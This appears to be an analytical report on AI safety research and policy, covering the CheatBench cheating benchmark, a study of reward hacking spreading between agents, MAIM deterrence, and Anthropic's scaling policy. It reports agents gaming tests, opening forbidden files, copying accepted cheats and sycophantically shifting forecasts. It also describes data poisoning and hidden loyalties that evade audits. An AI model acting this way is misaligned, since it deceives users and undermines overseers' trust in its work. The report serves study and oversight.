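Each task puts the agent in a situation where it has a reason to work honestly, such as a job interview or a contest, and leaves a clue that leads to a way of cheating. In one task, the agent competes with other players to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to look around and notice the pointer, but opening the file counts as cheating. In most categories, either an AI judge reads the record of the agent's actions or software classifies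 the recorded events. Cheating still counts if the agent admits it afterwards.

The last column below gives the lowest and highest rates among nine agents.

| Category | Example of cheating | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | Opening a file that claims to prove the conjecture | 52–98% |
| Visual tasks | Reading the coordinates of a photograph | 10–100% |
| Creative writing | Reading another job candidate's story | 0–100% |
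| Drawing competition | Reading the hidden marking criteria | 0–100% |
| Menial computation | Using code in an interview that forbids it | 10–100% |
| Biology | Reading a colleague's protein designs | 10–100% |
| Knowledge work | Copying a competitor's document | 0–100% |
| Board games | Asking the opponent's chess engine for moves | 0–100% |
| Sycophancy | Shifting a forecast towards the user's view | 9–35% |
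| Software engineering | Looking up the existing fix | 0–68% |

Sycophancy has a different kind of score, because no single reply proves it. Phan and colleagues measure how far the model's average forecast moves, as a share of the room it has to move. If a model puts the chance of an event at 40%, and at 55% after the user predicts it, the forecast has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The overall score is the average of the ten categories:

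| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Knowledge work | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
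| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

Even the best agent cheated in most of the mathematics tasks. In a protein-design task, the older Claude Opus 5 failed seven checks and then found a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file in its next action.

CheatBench mostly measures what agents do when honest effort keeps failing, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. In several tasks, honest work cannot succeed. For example, the jigsaw checker rejects the true number of pieces, and every valid drawing stays in sixth place. Other tests have found much lower rates. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested trying to cheat in cybersecurity tasks, with a rate of 14.1%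 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

It can also be debatable whether an act is cheating. The instructions for the writing task, for example, do not forbid reading the other candidate's story. Phan and colleagues argue that an interviewer shouldn't have to list every prohibited act, and that spelling out the rule would tell the agent what the test was for. This is reasonable, but the score then combines willingness to cheat with failure to understand what the user expects. AI judges are at least good at recognising clear cases, as *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found by comparing them with human reviewers.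 Most of CheatBench's definitions name a specific act, such as opening a file, which should make the judge's job easier.

Adding "Don't cheat!" helps to separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, so unstated expectations probably explain most of its cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Scores also depend heavily on the software through which a model acts. Across the nine categories other than sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% in its developer's own software and 96.6% in a general-purpose alternative.

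### How cheating spreads between agents

CheatBench's agents do not see one another cheat, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied what happens when agents can see another agent cheat. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid set each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

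Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specifically to pass a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw a cheating program that the system had accepted, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

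Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents probably copy cheats both because they take acceptance as permission and because the record shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Both reasons seem to matter, since agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones.

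Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent had six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

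Cheating carried over to a new problem only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

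The study's main strength is that Vaid controlled what most agents saw. In real incidents, it is difficult to establish whether seeing others' misconduct led agents to join in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that those agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. However, a similar pattern has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

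The main weakness is that 16,129 of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was also the best model on CheatBench, which suggests that training can do a lot to prevent cheating.

### AI wellbeing and political bias

CAIS's work in 2026 has also moved into less familiar areas, including AI wellbeing. In a paper published in April, CAIS researchers study "functional wellbeing", meaning that models behave as though some experiences were good for them and others bad. The researchers do not claim that current models are conscious. Several measures of functional wellbeing agreed more closely in larger models, and models tried to end bad experiences when they could. Berating a model lowered its wellbeing, while kindness and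 creative work raised it. The researchers also designed inputs called "euphorics" that raised wellbeing without reducing capabilities.

A paper from May is about covert political bias, which is hard to see in any single answer. A model might write a forceful essay for one party and a half-hearted one for its rival. The researchers compare answers across such cases and train the model to be consistent.

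Both projects appear to comply with the rule against raising capabilities. The work on political bias fairly clearly addresses the "high-consequence, societal-scale risks" that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gives as its focus, because one widely used model could influence a great many people in the same direction. The wellbeing paper is a looser fit, because it concerns harm that people might do to AI and most of CAIS's agenda is about protecting people. If models can suffer, the scale could be enormous, but that depends on an unanswered question about consciousness. The paper's finding that models act to end bad experiences is more directly relevant to safety, since developers need to know what their models will try to avoid.

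### What benchmarks can do, and who uses them

The WMDP benchmark has given researchers a shared way to check whether unlearning methods work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) used it to compare a new method with RMU, and found that the new method removed more hazardous knowledge and preserved slightly more general knowledge. But the comparison used small, old models, including Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had used in 2024, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work on a frontier model.

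A good score also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Phan and colleagues say that a low cheating rate on CheatBench only means that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. A model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a workable plan.

A benchmark can also lose its value once developers train models to do well on it. In a related case, Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid a training run in which its agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, though on CheatBench the agents that voiced suspicion cheated more often (74.6%) than those that did not (62.3%). An obvious trap could prompt both suspicion and cheating, so this difference does not show that suspicion leads to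 cheating.

It is easier to show that researchers use these benchmarks than that developers do. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers kept private many details of their own tests for dangerous knowledge, which makes it hard to tell whether WMDP has affected any release decision. CheatBench is too recent to have had much influence. Across the nine categories other than sycophancy, Claude Opus 5 cheated in about 49% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 11%, but Anthropic had already trained both models when CAIS published the benchmark.

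## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence between states

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states could threaten sabotage to deter one another from rushing to build more powerful AI. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

The strategy has three parts. Deterrence would discourage great powers from racing to superintelligence. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI, such as a model that can help design a virus, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It involves tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Most of the debate has been about deterrence.

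### How the threat is supposed to work

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

Suppose the US fully automated its AI research and China did not. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls such automated research an "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then grow until the US could build weapons that overcame China's nuclear deterrent. China would fear this because it could not rely on American promises to use such power peacefully. China would also be in danger if the US lost control of its AI.

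*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that China could also act against a US bid for superintelligence. Most AI labs have lax security, so a capable intelligence service can find out what they are doing. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

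A rival would start with small attacks and move up a ladder of escalation:

1. Covert sabotage, such as secretly interfering with a training run.
2. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
3. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Starting with mild measures gives the racing state a chance to back down. The US could threaten a Chinese project in the same way, so neither side could expect to finish first without interference. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that both would then accept inspections, which could gradually replace spying and sabotage. They present MAIM as a way to prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

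### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a state gains 10 if it races and succeeds, loses 5 if it races and a rival disables its project, and gets 0 if it holds back. If *p* is the chance that the rival disables the project, then

expected value of racing = 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*.

Racing pays only if *p* is below two thirds. At 50% it is worth 2.5, and at 80% it is worth −2.

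The result depends heavily on how much the state loses when sabotage succeeds:

| What the racing state loses | Size of loss | Racing pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what it would have given up by holding back | 0 | 100% |
| Its investment in the project | 5 | 67% |
| The project and much else, through wider attacks | 40 | 20% |

The first row is close to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue.

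Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. That state must spend money on protecting its project, and the threat of sabotage may push it towards less risky methods. It also reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker argument that it could prevent one.

The last row shows why a deterring state might be tempted to threaten more than the AI project. David Abecassis discusses this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives his own view, not MIRI's. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state building it regret trying. Denial is usually more stable, but if sabotage only delays a project, it may be too weak against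 a state that believes its survival is at stake. Punishment carries a much greater risk of war.

### Whether states would feel threatened enough

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since they think the US and China were probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could quickly widen a small gap, and that frontier developers are planning for such a recursion.

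Delaney gives another reason for doubt in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to disable all of a state's nuclear weapons before that state noticed. Nuclear forces can keep their command systems off outside networks, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough for a terrible retaliation.

But leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they perceived American AI as a severe threat, even if a dramatic shift in power turned out to be technically impossible.

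Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. There is a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the US alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result is imprecise because the inputs are one analyst's judgements, but it helps to show that the argument depends on all three steps holding.

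### Seeing a rival's progress

A state gains little from threatening to stop a rival's project at a certain point if it can't tell when the rival has reached that point. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. CAIS funds AI Frontiers, and Hendrycks edits it.

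Abecassis argues that developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and that they can improve a model considerably after training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. He also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to gain the right to inspect each other's projects, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

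Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on AI projects, and that states could also verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. The first point is true, but MAIM depends on visibility, so the problem remains. In the illustration, a state that suspects a secret project abroad might value restraint at −2 instead of 0. It would then expect to do better by racing whenever the chance of its own project being disabled was below 80%.

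MAIM also conflicts somewhat with nonproliferation. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would prevent foreign spies from monitoring AI projects and make cyberattacks harder, which could leave missiles as the alternative. But weaker security also makes models easier to steal. Developers would need to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining exposed to the most capable governments, and it is hard to see how they could reliably aim for that level.

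### Sabotage against dispersed or hidden computing

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Abecassis points out that developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

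A state could also spread training across many sites or build protected data centres underground. Cutting the electricity might not work either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on their own on-site backup power. The paper is about how the US could shut down AI on its own territory, but backup power would also reduce the effect of a foreign attack on the grid.

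*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that defending a project takes so much time and effort that it would badly hurt a state's competitiveness. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, and the US might then hesitate to use them for military purposes. It therefore seems plausible that sabotage could delay a project while computing remains concentrated in a few large sites, but the word "assured" in MAIM's name is harder to justify.

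### Where the red line lies

The most concrete red line Hendrycks has offered is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a fleet to take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and intervene, though others think it could take only days or weeks. Abecassis objects that a state that waits until such a fleet exists is reacting as late as possible.

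Automation is also gradual. A developer can hand over a little more research to AI each month, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. Critics call this "salami slicing". An earlier red line would have a different problem, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that programs better is more useful to ordinary businesses and better at AI research. This makes it hard to pursue competitiveness, the strategy's third part, while staying clearly away from the activity the first part forbids.

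Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. States can use regular talks to clarify what they will tolerate, and if talks fail, they can signal their limits with a small act of sabotage.

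Ambiguity probably deters extreme acts, but the power grid is a favourable example because everyone would notice if it went down. A lab's move from 90% to 95% automated research might go unnoticed. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would delay some benefits of AI and make deterrence similar to proposals for a treaty to stop development.

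### The risk of early attack

A state that expects its rival's project to become harder to sabotage has a reason to strike early. Rehman and colleagues warn that it might act on poor intelligence. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice.

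In the illustration, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if both states put the chance of being disabled above two thirds. But the illustration treats that chance as known and leaves out the harder part, the rival's decision to attack. China might hold back from attacking data centres on American soil for fear of retaliation. The US might suspect this and race despite the threat. War could follow if either side misjudged the other.

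Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a serious danger. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They argue that critics wrongly blame MAIM for a danger created by the race to superintelligence, and that the escalation ladder, talks and inspections would be safer than unplanned attacks.

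"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that states could attack each other's AI projects even if no one had proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But it also argues for international norms that are more accepting of sabotage, which could make an attack more likely as well as more orderly. Whether MAIM reduces the danger overall depends on whether states adopt the talks and inspections along with the threats. The threats are easier to adopt because each state can make them alone.

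Patell and Guest suggest that the US could try to reduce its adversaries' motive to attack by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Delaney sees some value in such assurances but doubts that they could bind a country that had already gained a decisive advantage, because other states could no longer put pressure on it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to attack an AI project before it succeeds. A nuclear strike is also a single, unmistakable event, unlike progress in AI. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state may not know who sabotaged its data centre, which would make retaliation less reliable.

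Hendrycks and Khoja say they used MAD mainly as a teaching aid. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. They say American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison.

This answers the narrower criticism, but it also means that MAD's record gives little support to MAIM. The Iranian case shows that a powerful state will sabotage a programme it fears. It is much weaker evidence about restraint between the US and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is even more sceptical and treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI's effects on deterrence.

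### What "AI Deterrence by Betrayal" adds

In May 2026 Adam Khoja, Hendrycks and six colleagues published *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, which describes another threat that might discourage racing. An adversary could turn an AI against its users instead of attacking a data centre. The Center for AI Safety's June 2026 newsletter, *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*, gives the example of a country making its enemy's autonomous weapons attack their own side.

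One method is to put text, images or code online with subtle patterns that influence any model trained on them. Developers collect so much data that they cannot reliably filter out every poisoned sample. A more sophisticated attacker could break into a developer's systems and change the weights directly. If leaders take these possibilities seriously, they may hesitate to use AI in high-stakes operations. Developers may also be slower to let AI do their research, because a disloyal model could pass its disloyalty on to a more capable successor.

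Poisoning public data could help with two of MAIM's weaknesses. An adversary can do it without knowing how far a rival has progressed, and hiding a data centre does not protect a model that trains on internet data. The threat also applies directly to automated research, without anyone having to agree on a red line.

The technical evidence is mixed. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train downloadable models to have hidden loyalties that escape "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. But those researchers control the training, which puts them in a much stronger position than someone who plants data and hopes a developer collects it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that training often has unintended effects. In one experiment, models trained on insecure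 code went on to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans.

This unpredictability makes betrayal unreliable for an attacker who wants a specific result. It might still frighten a developer, because a botched attempt could leave a powerful model with goals that nobody chose.

Deterrence also requires people to change their behaviour, and there is little sign of that so far. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, and that agencies are adopting it for intelligence analysis and military operations while adversaries have growing incentives to compromise it. Better defences would weaken the deterrent further, though they would improve safety in other ways.

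### Signs of government interest

It is unclear whether any government had adopted MAIM by late 2026. A state preparing covert sabotage would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public statements is only weak evidence against adoption. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why states had not gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that states will target data centres that train and run military AI, and compares this with Cold War target lists of airfields and missile silos.

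*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, calls for a national AI deterrence strategy and describes the lack of one as a significant gap in US policy. The strategy is meant to protect American AI by committing the US to responses such as economic sanctions if another state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. If China found that commitment credible, it would work against MAIM, which relies on each side's projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage.

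## Anthropic and the argument for building at the frontier

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and it builds frontier models anyway. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's explanation from Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to less careful ones.

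### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's argument starts from the premise that someone will build powerful AI whatever the company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because its benefits are so great. The premise is convincing for a single company, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers would carry on if Anthropic closed. It is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because every developer can reason the same way, and together they create the race that each treats as a given.

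Amodei also holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and he rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. Cheating rates on CheatBench varied widely between models, which gives his view some support because it suggests that training choices matter a great deal. But the rates also varied widely among Anthropic's own models, so a careful developer does not always produce well-behaved ones.

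The rest of the argument concerns what a careful developer can do from the frontier. It can study the most advanced models, and it can show rivals and governments that stronger safeguards are affordable. This lowers total risk only if the gain outweighs the extra speed that another strong competitor brings. If better practices cut the risk by a share *s*, and faster development raises it by a share *a*, then

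new risk = old risk × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *a*).

Suppose the risk from advanced AI would be 10% without Anthropic, and its influence cuts that by a fifth. If Anthropic also speeds up AI development and this raises the remaining risk by a tenth, the result is 8.8%, which is lower than without Anthropic. If the added speed raises the remaining risk by a quarter, the two effects cancel out, and beyond that Anthropic makes things worse. These numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, so people can agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about whether it has made the world safer.

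### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals through a *race to the top*, in which competition pushes developers to match each other's safety practices. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff and customers. Amodei stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

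Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but the evidence is his own recollection.

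Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic has also made the stronger claim that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, criticised the company for that comment in October 2026, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled this better.

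Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how the company's view of this tension shifted. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until late summer 2026 and believes its founders were sincere. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, made a similar criticism. According to Fortune (2026), he thought people at Anthropic grasp the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first".

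There is also evidence that Anthropic accepts commercial losses for safety. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Anthropic made them generally available once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. One company's restraint can therefore give defenders only a few months before other developers' models have similar capabilities.

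### The original Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. It is a good test of the race to the top because rivals' responses to it are public.

The policy was built on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards of a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 includes stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

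In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the policy implied a promise to stop developing and deploying a model if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In 2023 the policy's escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore depended on what rivals did well before 2026, although many people took it to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

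Anthropic mostly kept to the procedures, but in 2024 it admitted a few lapses, including one round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026).

When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) also assessed how far its original hopes had come true:

| What Anthropic hoped the policy would do | What it reports happened |
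|---|---|
| Force the company to build safeguards in time | It developed better filters for dangerous content and activated ASL-3 in May 2025 |
| Prompt other developers to adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require such frameworks |
| Create agreement about risk when models reached a threshold | This mostly failed, because it was often unclear whether a model had reached one |
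| Lead governments to help with safeguards too hard for one company | Government action has been slow |

Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. This is the best evidence that a frontier developer can set norms, but it is weaker evidence that those norms reduce risk, because there is still little research on how well the frameworks work.

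### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are:

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
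| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, holding even against well-resourced attackers |
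| Opportunities for an AI to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically and pursue ambitious security projects | A strong argument covering attacks by states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

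Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also argues that some of the higher requirements are beyond any single company. RAND, for example, considers its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic changed RAND's next level down, which is meant to stop theft by states, from a commitment to a recommendation.

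The ambiguous thresholds also caused a practical problem. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a longer laboratory study is finished, more powerful models are available. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

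The threshold for AI research shows why critics were suspicious, because Anthropic dropped a requirement just as it was becoming hard to avoid. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic was not avoiding the subject, though, since it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

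Anthropic has kept a weaker form of the pause. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. These conditions may rarely hold. In the LessWrong essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it matters.

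### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and later versions

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer is mandatory only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

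Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case about misalignment into a series of linked claims. It argues, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe even if it had. This format is useful because critics can challenge a specific claim. The report also lists weak points in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

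The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not promise to meet. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

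Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the rate of overall AI progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust request outside reviews and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
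- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new types of weapons.
- Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Activation could have meant a pause under the original design, but it no longer does.

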